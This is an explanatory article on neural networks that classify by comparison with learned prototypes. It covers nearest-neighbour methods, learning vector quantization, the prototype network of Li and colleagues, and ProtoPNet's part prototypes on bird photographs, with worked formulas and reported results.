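# Neural networks that classify by comparison with learned prototypes

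## What a prototype is

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how close it lies to a small number of reference points, called prototypes. Training puts each prototype at or near a real training example, so that a person can view it as a picture or a passage of text. Given a photograph of a bird, an ordinary image classifier returns only the name of the species. A prototype network also returns the pictures closest to the photograph, which its designers offer as the reason for the answer. Researchers dispute how much of the answer the pictures explain, partly because different authors use the word "prototype" for different objects.

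### Distance between two pictures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, each input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 brightness values, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network usually has an encoder that turns the picture into another list of numbers, often a much shorter one, and a last layer that turns that list into a score for each class. The encoder in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shortens the 784 values to 40. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the encoder to reduce errors on labelled examples.

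An encoder that outputs forty numbers for a picture places it at a point in a forty-dimensional space, called the latent space, just as two coordinates give a point on a map. As on a map, the squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per picture, and places a training picture of a 4 at (1, 5), a training picture of a 9 at (4, 5), and a new, untidy digit at (2, 4). The squared distance from the new digit to the 4 is 1 + 1 = 2, and to the 9 it is 4 + 1 = 5, so a classifier that goes by the nearest example labels the new digit a 4.

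The same sum works on the 784 raw pixels, without an encoder, but it measures similarity poorly. If a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels go dark and 20 others light up. Counting white as 1 and black as 0, the squared distance between the two images is 40. An entirely black image differs from the original stroke in only 20 pixels, so by pixel distance the stroke is closer to an empty image than to its own shifted copy. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, LeCun and Denker, 1993) illustrates a less artificial case, in which pixel distance matches a handwritten digit with the wrong one of two stored examples because the right one is rotated and has a thicker line. In photographs, the background is a further problem, since pictures of two different birds against the same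 blue sky agree in most of their pixels.

For digits, an engineer can list the changes that should not matter, such as rotation and thickness, and build a distance that ignores them. Nobody has such a list for telling one sparrow from another, so an encoder learns its distance from the labels instead. If the labels give the camera angle, for example, training can bring a red car and a blue car close together when they face the same way. But because a deep network defines the latent space, it is unclear why two inputs lie close together or far apart in it, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*.

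### A real example that stands for others

Li and colleagues call the word "prototype" overloaded and define it by two conditions. Each prototype must be identical or "very close" to some training example, and together the prototypes must represent the data as a whole. The first condition gives a person something real to look at. The second rules out a set made up entirely of 7s when the data include other digits. The definition sets no maximum distance for "very close" and no limit on the number of prototypes, so, read strictly, the entire training set satisfies it.

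Nearest-neighbour classification, an old and respectable method, stores every labelled example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. It is the simplest form of case-based reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by retrieving similar problems with known solutions. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, connect this kind of reasoning to studies of human decisions, including those of experienced firefighters, who match a new fire to a typical one and recall what worked there. A nearest-neighbour program can always show the stored case it used, but it cannot give an overview, because nobody will look through thousands of cases.

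Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, supplied the missing requirement of smallness. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate example and look for a set of prototypes whose balls take in as many training points of their own class as possible, as few of other classes as possible, and number as few as possible. In symbols, their method minimises

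$$\text{points left uncovered} + \text{wrong coverings} + \lambda \times \text{number of prototypes},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one more prototype. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they add prototypes one at a time, always taking the one that improves the total most.

They tested this on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes, using a distance that allows for rotation and thickness. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 other 1s and only four examples of other digits. At the setting with the lowest error, the method kept just seven of the 1,005 examples of the digit 1, which people write in much the same way, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros. It misclassified 2.49 per cent of the test digits at that setting, against 3.09 per cent for nearest-neighbour classification with all the examples. But it needed 3,372 prototypes, which is close to half the training set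 and too many for a person to study. Each prototype after the first 458 added only itself to the examples covered.

Kim and colleagues kept the rule that a prototype must be an actual observation and also identified which of its features matter. Their Bayesian Case Model is a statistical model that sorts data into clusters and picks one observation and a few defining features for each cluster. From a collection of recipes, it chose one called "Generic Chili Recipe" to represent a cluster, with beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining features. In an experiment, 24 people assigned recipes, shown only as lists of ingredients, to clusters. They were right 85.9 per cent of the time when a prototype recipe's ingredients described each cluster, and 71.3 per cent when the description was a list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. The participants did not see the defining features,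 so the higher accuracy seems to have come from the real example. They expressed no preference for it, though, and the task measured their understanding of groups in the data, not of why a neural network gave a particular answer.

### Other things with the same name

Methods that use prototypes, or something that serves the same purpose, differ in what training adjusts, whether the prototype corresponds to a real example, and what a person can look at.

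| Method | What training adjusts | Real example behind it | What a person can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Nothing | Always | The stored examples |
| Prototype selection | Which examples to keep | Always | The chosen examples |
| Bayesian Case Model | Which example stands for a cluster, and its key features | Always | The example and its key features |
| Learning vector quantization | The position of each vector | Not required | The vector, drawn as an input |
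| Few-shot class averages | The encoder | Only with one example per class | Usually nothing recognisable |
| Prototype Transformer | The vectors and the rest of the network | None | Texts that activate the vector strongly |
| Network of Li and colleagues | The vectors and the rest of the network | One close by | A picture reconstructed from the vector |

Learning vector quantization is the oldest of the methods that let prototypes move. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s, and Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe the family that grew from it. The program starts with a few vectors, each with a class label, and goes through the training examples one by one. In the simplest version it finds the vector $w$ nearest to the example $x$ and, if the labels agree, moves it a little closer:

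$$w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon\,(x - w).$$

If the labels disagree, the plus sign becomes a minus and the vector moves away from the example. With a step size $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, an example at (4, 2) moves a vector of its own class from (2, 2) to (2.2, 2). A popular later version moves both the nearest vector of the example's class and the nearest vector of a different class, but only when the example falls near the border between them.

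The vectors end up among the examples of their class but need not be identical to any of them. Saralajew and colleagues still consider the method interpretable, because its vectors are in the same space as the inputs and a person can follow the distance formula. Bien and Tibshirani are more critical, pointing out that when the inputs are words, a vector that blends hundreds of words has little meaning for a reader. The problem is milder with pictures. When Bien and Tibshirani averaged images of digits using a related clustering method, the results were blurred digits, while the examples selected by their own method were sharp.

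Input-space prototypes can also be very large. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that one prototype per class for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, takes 150 million numbers, whereas ResNet50, a standard network, has 26 million in total. Two reasons to move prototypes into latent space are this size and the lower accuracy of the older methods compared with deep networks.

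Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, made that move for a different purpose. In few-shot classification a program must handle new classes from a handful of labelled examples each. Their method encodes the examples of a class and takes the average:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $S_k$ the set of examples of class $k$, and $c_k$ the prototype. A new input most probably belongs to the class with the nearest average. The average has a good geometrical reason behind it, because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the examples. Legibility plays no part. With one example per class the average is simply that example's encoding, and it meets Li and colleagues' condition of closeness by accident. With five it will generally match none of them. In a test with photographs from five unfamiliar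 classes, accuracy was 49.42 per cent with one example per class and 68.20 per cent with five, so the method works better in the very setting where its prototypes stop being examples. Li and colleagues add that a picture reconstructed from such an average will not generally resemble a natural image.

Snell and colleagues also work out a small piece of algebra that matters well beyond few-shot learning. Write $z$ for the encoded input and expand the squared distance:

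$$-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2 = -z\cdot z + 2\,c_k\cdot z - c_k\cdot c_k.$$

When a network has one prototype $p$ per class and scores each class by squared distance, the score expands to $z\cdot z - 2p\cdot z + p\cdot p$, where $z$ is the encoder's output. The term $z\cdot z$ is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs plus a constant, which is what the last layer of an ordinary network computes. Comparing an input with prototypes can therefore be the same calculation as applying an ordinary last layer, and in that case describing it in terms of distance explains nothing extra. If prototypes make the network easier to understand, it is because each one has a recognisable example attached.

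*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose prototypes are 32 trainable vectors in each layer. They replace attention, the mechanism that lets each word draw on the words before it in a standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models. The model compares each word with every vector, and the result determines how much of the word's information flows into that vector's channel, from which later words can read. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model predicts text well, and no step pulls them towards the encoding of any passage.

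To find out what a channel carries, the researchers took the ten texts that activated it most and had another language model, GPT-5.1, name their common theme. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how distinct the theme was, the channels averaged 6.52, against 5.02 for the attention heads of a comparable standard model. Each channel still mixed nearly four unrelated themes on average. Some labels do correspond to something in the model's workings. When the researchers disrupted a channel they had identified with the concept "female", the probability of the word "women" fell by as much as 16.6 per cent in their test sentences. They nonetheless advise readers to treat the labels as approximations. Although the channel is part of the computation, its label is a post-hoc explanation, fitted to the network after training.

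Even some image classifiers don't tie their prototypes to real examples. Saralajew and colleagues compared 13 earlier deep networks of this kind and found that eight set their prototypes to encodings from the training data, a step known as projection. Some recent designs have dropped this step, and their prototypes amount to ordinary network filters. Authors also disagree on how much of an input a prototype should cover. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) separate prototypes of whole objects from part prototypes, which stand for a piece of an image such as a beak. They consider the usual description of a part too loose to act on, because a barb belongs to a feather, a feather to a wing and a wing to a bird, and any of the four could qualify.

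### The bird photographs

Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on part prototypes, and 42 of them deal with images. The field developed around fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart classes that look very similar, and its standard test is a set of bird photographs called CUB-200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and describe them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The set has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. The usual split, which the machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes, has 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

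The task is hard for people too. Many sparrows look almost identical even to expert birdwatchers, while two photographs of one species can differ greatly if one bird is flying and the other is half hidden behind a branch. In 2011 the dataset creators' program identified the right species in only 10.3 per cent of uncropped photographs, and in 17.3 per cent when they gave it the true positions of the bird's parts.

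Those positions are a large part of the dataset's value for research on prototypes, because researchers can use them to check whether a prototype that supposedly stands for a beak matches beaks. Five paid online workers marked 15 parts, such as the beak and the belly, in each photograph. Workers also recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a part. Accuracy figures need more caution, because an encoder may already have trained on some of the test photographs. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its photographs overlap with those in ImageNet, and many encoders are trained on ImageNet before being trained on the bird photographs.

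## Training prototypes to lie close to encoded examples

Li and colleagues built their prototype network for handwritten digits, computer-drawn cars and small greyscale pictures of clothes, which are simpler than pictures of birds. The prototypes begin as random points in latent space, so at first they don't correspond to any picture. Training moves them towards the encodings of real examples while the network learns to classify.

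### From a picture to a class

For a digit $x$, the encoder's output $z = f(x)$ is a list of 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The prototype layer then computes the squared distance from $z$ to each of the $m$ prototypes:

$$d_j = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2.$$

The last layer multiplies these distances by learned weights and adds them up, which gives class $k$ the score

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j.$$

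Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by replacing each score $v_k$ with $e^{v_k}$ and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, because nobody knows beforehand how many prototypes each digit needs.

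The network also has a decoder, which turns a list of 40 numbers back into a picture. The decoder isn't used to classify new pictures, but it can draw a prototype, because a prototype is also a list of 40 numbers.

### Two terms that hold prototypes near examples

Training lowers a cost with four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2.$$

The classification error $E$ rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The reconstruction error $R$ is the average squared difference between a training picture and the picture that the decoder makes from its encoding. The numbers $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other terms count relative to $E$. The last two terms tie the prototypes to the $n$ training examples:

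$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2.$$

$R_1$ is the average squared distance between a prototype and its nearest encoded example. A low value means that the prototypes have real examples close by. $R_2$ is the average squared distance between an encoded example and its nearest prototype. A low value means that the prototypes cover the data, with few examples far from all of them.

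Suppose the encoder outputs a single number per picture and places four training pictures at 0, 1, 4 and 5, with prototypes at 0.5 and 4. The prototype at 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.25 to its nearest example, and the one at 4 coincides with an example, so $R_1$ is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. The examples have squared distances of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 1 to their nearest prototypes, so $R_2$ is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. Moving the first prototype to 0 puts both prototypes on examples, which lowers $R_1$ to zero. But the example at 1 is now one unit from its nearest prototype, so $R_2$ rises to 0.5.

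| First prototype at | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.406 | 0.438 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Placing a prototype exactly on an example can therefore reduce coverage. If both terms have the same weight, as they did in the digit experiment, positions 0 and 0.5 give the same total loss, and 0.25 gives a lower one. The loss is lowest when this prototype is near an example but not on it.

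Training also moves the encoded examples. The encoder can lower both terms by placing similar pictures closer together, for instance by sending the pictures at 0 and 1 to the same point. The reconstruction error limits this, because the decoder returns the same output for any two pictures encoded at the same point, so it cannot reconstruct both exactly if they differ.

Computing $R_1$ exactly would be slow, because finding each prototype's nearest example would mean encoding all 55,000 training digits again after every small adjustment to the encoder. Li and colleagues search only the minibatch, the random sample of 250 digits used for that adjustment. A random sample estimates the other terms well because they are averages over examples. A minimum is harder to estimate, because the nearest example in a sample is never closer than the nearest in the whole set and is usually farther away.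 If the sample contains only the pictures at 1 and 5, then prototypes at 0 and 4 have an $R_1$ of 1, even though both coincide with training examples, and the adjustment pulls them off those examples. The next sample pulls them somewhere else, which tends to leave a prototype among several similar examples instead of on one of them.

### Digits, cars and clothes

Li and colleagues trained a network with 15 prototypes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.22 per cent of 10,000 test digits correctly. A network with an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer scored 99.24 per cent, and one that also lacked the decoder scored 99.23 per cent, so the prototype network misclassified only one or two more digits than the others. This is a weak test of whether prototypes reduce accuracy, since a conventional network had already reached 99.2 per cent in 1998 and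 there was little room for a difference to show.

Training produced three prototypes of the digit 6, three of 2, two of 3, and one of each of the other seven digits, though nobody had assigned the prototypes to digits in advance. The three 6s have loops that close in different places.

The second collection shows cars from 11 angles, and the task is to name the angle. The network used 11 prototypes and classified 93.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, against 94.2 per cent for a version without prototypes or decoder. The difference is one picture out of 154.

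Li and colleagues also used the cars to test what $R_1$ and $R_2$ contribute. When they trained without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real pictures, whether or not $R_2$ was present. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer represented all of the data. Both results fit the formulas, but they rest on looking at one set of decoded pictures per condition, not on a measured distance.

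On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits, the network scored 89.95 per cent. Conventional networks of similar complexity had scored between 87.6 and 92.5 per cent.

### Why the largest weights are negative

In the digit network, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0. The weight is negative because the last layer receives distances, which grow as the input becomes less similar to the prototype. A picture at a squared distance of 0.1 from this prototype loses about 2.6 points from its score for 0, and a picture at a squared distance of 1 loses about 25.7. The correct class gets the highest score because it loses the least. When Li and colleagues put in a picture of a 6, its three nearest prototypes were the three 6s, and the network gave the class 6 a probability of 99.99 per cent, largely because the digits that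 the picture does not resemble received large penalties.

One of the 15 prototypes doesn't fit the pattern. It looks like a 2, but its weight for class 2 is −2.69, while its weights for 7 and 8 are stronger, at −4.82 and −4.14. A picture far from this prototype is therefore unlikely to be any of the three digits. Li and colleagues point out that the drawing would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper left end to its lower right end. This may be why the three classes share it, but a person who saw only the drawing would take it as evidence for a 2.

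Adding up squared distances has a further effect when a class has several prototypes. Suppose a class has prototypes at 0 and 4 on a line, each with a weight of −1. The score of an input at $z$ is then

$$-z^2 - (z-4)^2 = -2(z-2)^2 - 8,$$

which is highest at 2, halfway between them. An input that lies exactly on a prototype scores −16, and an input at 2, which resembles neither, scores −8. The same algebra holds in 40 dimensions. Unless the weights for a class add up to zero, its score depends only on the distance to a single point, which is a weighted combination of all the prototypes. That point may be far from every training example, and the explanation contains no picture of it.

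### What a decoded picture leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that two nearby points in latent space should decode to similar pictures, because the decoder is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output. A decoded prototype still differs from a real picture, because the prototype is a little way from the nearest encoded example and the decoder does not reproduce even that example exactly. For digits, the decoder's own error was small. The squared error summed over an image's 784 pixels averaged 4.22, which amounts to about 7 per cent of the brightness range at a typical pixel.

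Other decoded pictures lost more detail. The cars all had the same average colour, and the clothes had the right outlines but few stripes, collars or textures. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network had learned which features matter for the task. Another, simpler explanation is that if several different pictures have nearly the same encoding, the decoder minimises its squared error by outputting their average, which removes stripes whether or not they matter to the classification.

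This problem is much worse with photographs, which vary far more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, report that the decoder "fails to produce realistic prototype images" when trained on natural images. They removed it and set each prototype equal to the encoding of a patch of a training photograph, so the patch itself serves as the prototype's picture. They also found the network easier to train without a decoder.

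### Heartbeats and restaurant reviews

$R_1$ and $R_2$ do not require the input to be a picture. Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, applied the autoencoder network to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They saved 15-second traces from premature babies as images and trained the network, with ten prototypes, to distinguish normal heart rate, mild slowing, and moderate or severe slowing. Unlike digits, these classes blend into one another. They found that in such data, prototypes move to the edge of the region of latent space that the examples occupy and come to represent extreme cases, which are little help in classifying borderline ones.

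To counter this, Gee and colleagues added a penalty for prototypes that lie close together, and accuracy rose from 92.1 to 93.1 per cent at the best setting. Two prototypes for severe slowing of the heartbeat then showed different patterns, one with steadily lengthening gaps between beats and the other with a single long gap. The penalty was less useful for pauses in breathing, where accuracy was 81.4 per cent without it and ranged from 77.1 to 82.3 per cent with it, depending on its weight. They kept the decoder for training but displayed each prototype as the nearest real trace.

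A decoder is especially awkward for text, because a slightly wrong sentence may make no sense. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) used no decoder. Their encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, and its state after the last item is the encoding of the whole sequence. They kept $R_1$ and $R_2$, and every four passes through the training data they replaced each prototype with the nearest encoding of a training sequence. A person inspecting a prototype then sees a real training sequence, such as a complete restaurant review or the list of faults that a car has reported.

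They changed the arithmetic of the explanation too. Instead of passing on the squared distance $d_j$, their prototype layer outputs

$$a_j = e^{-d_j},$$

which is 1 when input and prototype coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The last layer may not use negative weights, so every prototype on display counts in favour of a class. In the earlier example with prototypes at 0 and 4, and weights of 1, an input on either prototype now scores about 1 and an input halfway between them about 0.04. The prototypes have become the places where the score is high.

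For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", the network computed a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service", which has a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, and of 0.30 to "service is really slow", which has a weight of 1.1. The first adds about 1.45 to the negative score and the second 0.33. A reader can check the sum but can't see why the encoder produced a similarity of 0.69.

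On three datasets, networks with prototypes were slightly less accurate than the same kind of encoder without them. They scored 95.5 against 95.6 per cent for telling positive from negative reviews, 97.0 against 97.4 for sorting proteins into families, and 97.7 against 98.0 for classifying heartbeats. For heartbeats, the prototypes changed precision and recall more than accuracy. Average precision across the classes, the share of a class's predictions that are right, fell from 90.0 to 85.0 per cent, while average recall, the share of a class's examples that the network found, rose from 89.3 to 92.6.

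Real sequences can be long, so Ming and colleagues also shortened the prototypes for reviews and proteins. A search program deletes items one at a time and keeps the versions whose encodings stay closest to the prototype. This cut the average review prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1 and the average protein prototype from 274.5 amino acids to 130.7, with no significant loss of accuracy. The network uses the encoding of the shortened version, so the displayed prototype is accurate, although nobody wrote the text in that form.

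### Do people pick the same review?

Ming and colleagues then tested whether people would choose the same nearest prototype as the network. They used the positive-or-negative review classifier, which had 80 prototypes with substantial weights, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed a review and three prototype reviews, and asked which prototype expressed the most similar sentiment. One was the nearest to the review in latent space, and the other two were random picks from the remaining prototypes. Participants could also answer "None of the above".

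The 70 questions were split over four questionnaires with 20 respondents each. The researchers removed people who failed checks, for example by answering a repeated question inconsistently, which left an average of 12.5 responses per question. They counted the most popular answer as correct and left out questions where this was "None of the above". The network was correct on 61.8 per cent of questions, compared with 66.7 per cent for the average participant. Random choice among the three reviews would give about 33 per cent.

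The researchers next examined the prototypes behind the network's wrong answers. They deleted a prototype if the reviews around it expressed mixed sentiments, and replaced it with a better one if the reviews agreed but the prototype represented them badly. They deleted five prototypes, replaced 13, and trained the network further with the prototypes held fixed. Its classification accuracy barely changed. In a second round with new responses, the network's choice was correct 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent for the average participant.

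The network's similarity measure is clearly related to the sentiment people perceive. The benefit of the revision is less certain, because each round had at most 70 questions, so a rise of 6.4 points amounts to fewer than five questions. The human benchmark is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the majority less than half the time. Random alternatives are easy to reject, because a glowing review is seldom hard to tell from a complaint about slow service. The test would have been harder if the alternatives had been the second and third nearest prototypes.

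### How much of a sequence to compare

A single review can praise the food and criticise the service, so similarity to a whole review is ambiguous. Later text classifiers therefore often compare smaller units. *ProtoryNet* (2020) matches each sentence of a text to a prototype and classifies the text by the resulting sequence of prototypes. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) compares pieces of sentences and is designed for texts that can carry several labels at once. It first groups the pieces around prototypes without using the labels, then learns which prototypes go with which label.

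Other researchers kept longer texts whole and used encoders from language models already trained on large amounts of text. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, combined such encoders with terms that draw prototypes towards examples of their own class and away from those of other classes. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, used $R_1$ and $R_2$ with three language models, and adjusted only the final layer of each because training did not converge otherwise. They tested whether small changes to a text, such as misspellings or synonyms, would change the answer. Networks with prototypes generally withstood these changes better than the same language models without prototypes. The advantage shrank when there were few prototypes or when the training examples clustered very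 tightly around them, which a strong $R_2$ encourages.

A language model's encodings also contain much that is irrelevant to the task, so Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, gave each number in the encoding its own learned weight in the similarity calculation. With one encoder, this raised accuracy on news articles from 78.67 to 86.13 per cent. They set each prototype to the nearest training sentence of its class, then looked for the words responsible for a match by deleting words and recomputing the similarity. In a test on film reviews, removing the words found this way lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points on average. This word selection is a post-hoc explanation, added to the built-in one because a matching sentence alone doesn't show which words produced the match.

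For time series, too, some researchers use "prototype" to mean a complete series and others a stretch of one, as Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) note in *ProtoTSNet*. They use stretches, and tested their method on 30 datasets that record several measurements at once. These measurements may have little to do with one another, unlike the colours of a photograph, so the encoder processes different subsets of them separately before combining the results. Elhadri and colleagues found only two papers on text and four on sequences for their survey, and think it is still unclear how to define prototypes for text and sensor readings.

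### Prototypes learned before the labels

In the networks described so far, labels help determine where the prototypes lie. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learned 1,000 ECG prototypes without diagnoses, by training an encoder to produce similar outputs for different recordings of the same patient. For a new task, a program assigned 14 prototypes to each diagnosis according to how well they separated patients with and without it, then replaced each prototype with the nearest segment of a real ECG labelled with that diagnosis.

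Seven final-year medical students then judged prototypes for 20 test cases, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 91.4 per cent of the new prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4 per cent of those learned with labels from the start. The reported p-value, 0.0156, is the smallest possible with seven people, so all seven must have preferred the new prototypes on average. However, the network trained with labels from the start was more accurate on that dataset. Training for accuracy can evidently favour segments that separate the diagnoses well but don't look typical to a clinician. The study covered only four diagnoses and only cases that both networks had classified correctly. Song and colleagues also caution that their one-second segments may be too short to capture rhythms that extend over several beats.

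### The same two terms in a language model

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied $R_1$ and $R_2$ to models that predict the next word, with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Before each prediction, an ordinary language model computes an internal list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for every possible next word. The paper's design approximates this list with a weighted sum of a few prototypes, typically 16 out of 1,024, and keeps the remainder. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score is the sum of one contribution from each of these prototypes and one from the remainder.

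Ley and colleagues measured the effect of the two terms, which Li and colleagues had judged by comparing decoded pictures by eye. They trained small models on simple children's stories and computed how similar each prototype was to the nearest encoding in a long run of text, on a scale where 1 means both point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.179 without $R_1$ and $R_2$ and 0.987 with them, while the average prediction error rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured words such as "tiger" and "gorilla" in the model trained without the two terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in the model trained with them.

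These prototypes stay close to real encodings but are not set equal to any of them. Ley and colleagues chose this because a passage in the training data has only one next word, while the model's internal state has to represent many possible ones. They treat a prototype as the centre of a group of similar passages, and show the group. Closeness also depends on the number of prototypes. The average similarity fell to 0.823 with 4,096 prototypes instead of 1,024.

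The remainder lets some information bypass the prototypes, but its effect on predictions is fairly small. Removing it raised the prediction error by 0.636, compared with 8.076 for removing the prototypes. Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an already trained model. Its predictions stayed about as good, but the average similarity to the nearest encoding reached at most 0.473, roughly half the value when the encoder and prototypes were trained together.

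## Prototypes for parts of an image, set equal to training patches

Comparing whole photographs is a poor way to tell bird species apart, because two sparrows may differ only in the crown or the wing bars, while the rest of their photographs differ in pose and background. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, for this task. It compares each prototype with small pieces of the encoded photograph, so one prototype can stand for a head and another for a wing. By the end of training, each prototype exactly equals the encoding of a piece of one training photograph, which ties prototypes to the data more tightly than $R_1$ does. They released the paper in 2018 and published it in 2019, and most later work on part prototypes starts from their design.

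### Forty-nine patches, two thousand prototypes

The encoder begins with the convolutional layers of a standard image network, such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Two small extra layers then process each position separately. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the output is a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a latent patch, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although pixels outside the square also affect the latent patch.

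A prototype is a list of the same length. Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes, a number chosen before training, for a total of 2,000. For every photograph, the network computes the squared distance from each prototype to each of the 49 latent patches, or 98,000 distances. In *Similarity or distance?*, a PyTorch forum user asked why the code for this step begins by squaring the encoder's output. The squares are used to compute the $z\cdot z$ term in the expanded squared distance, and standard convolution routines can compute the rest.

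The network then turns distances into similarity scores. If $d^2$ is the squared distance between a prototype and a latent patch, the score is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

with the natural logarithm. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents numerical overflow, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) explains, since without it the score would be infinite when prototype and patch coincide. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

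| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

For small distances, dividing the squared distance by ten adds about 2.3 to the score, until the squared distance gets close to $\varepsilon$. The score is always positive, so even a prototype that resembles nothing in the photograph contributes a little.

The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map, and the network uses only the highest of them in its prediction. A prototype of a wing bar therefore gets the same score wherever the wing bar is in the photograph, and a second wing bar adds nothing to it. The map can also be enlarged into a heat map for readers.

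In the example that Chen and colleagues use to introduce the network, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. Solving the formula for the distance gives

$$d^2 = \frac{1 - \varepsilon e^{s}}{e^{s} - 1},$$

which is about 0.02 for the first prototype and 0.31 for the second. Any smaller $\varepsilon$ gives the same two values after rounding. The Brewer's sparrow prototype is about 16 times as far away in squared distance, yet its score is still more than a third of the other. Both distances are also small compared with the largest possible one. If the lists have 128 entries, a typical entry differs by about 0.01 in the first comparison and 0.05 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network separates the two species by a fine difference between two close matches.

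For each class, the last layer takes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores, using learned weights, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the largest contributions shown in the paper come from a head prototype (score 6.499) and a wing prototype (score 4.392).

Like the exponential in the network of Ming and colleagues, the logarithm makes a class's score high at its prototypes instead of between them. ProtoPNet is also not equivalent to an ordinary last layer. A classifier with one squared distance per class is equivalent because a term shared by every class cancels. In ProtoPNet that term doesn't cancel, because of the logarithm and because different prototypes can pick different patches.

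### Stage one: shaping the latent space

Training has three stages, which the researchers can repeat in a cycle. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together by gradient descent, with the weights of the last layer fixed. It lowers the classification error plus two costs, each multiplied by a constant that sets its importance:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2,$$

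$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the class of photograph $x_i$, and $z$ runs over the photograph's 49 latent patches. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every training photograph has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so training lowers it by pushing the patches of a photograph away from the prototypes of other classes.

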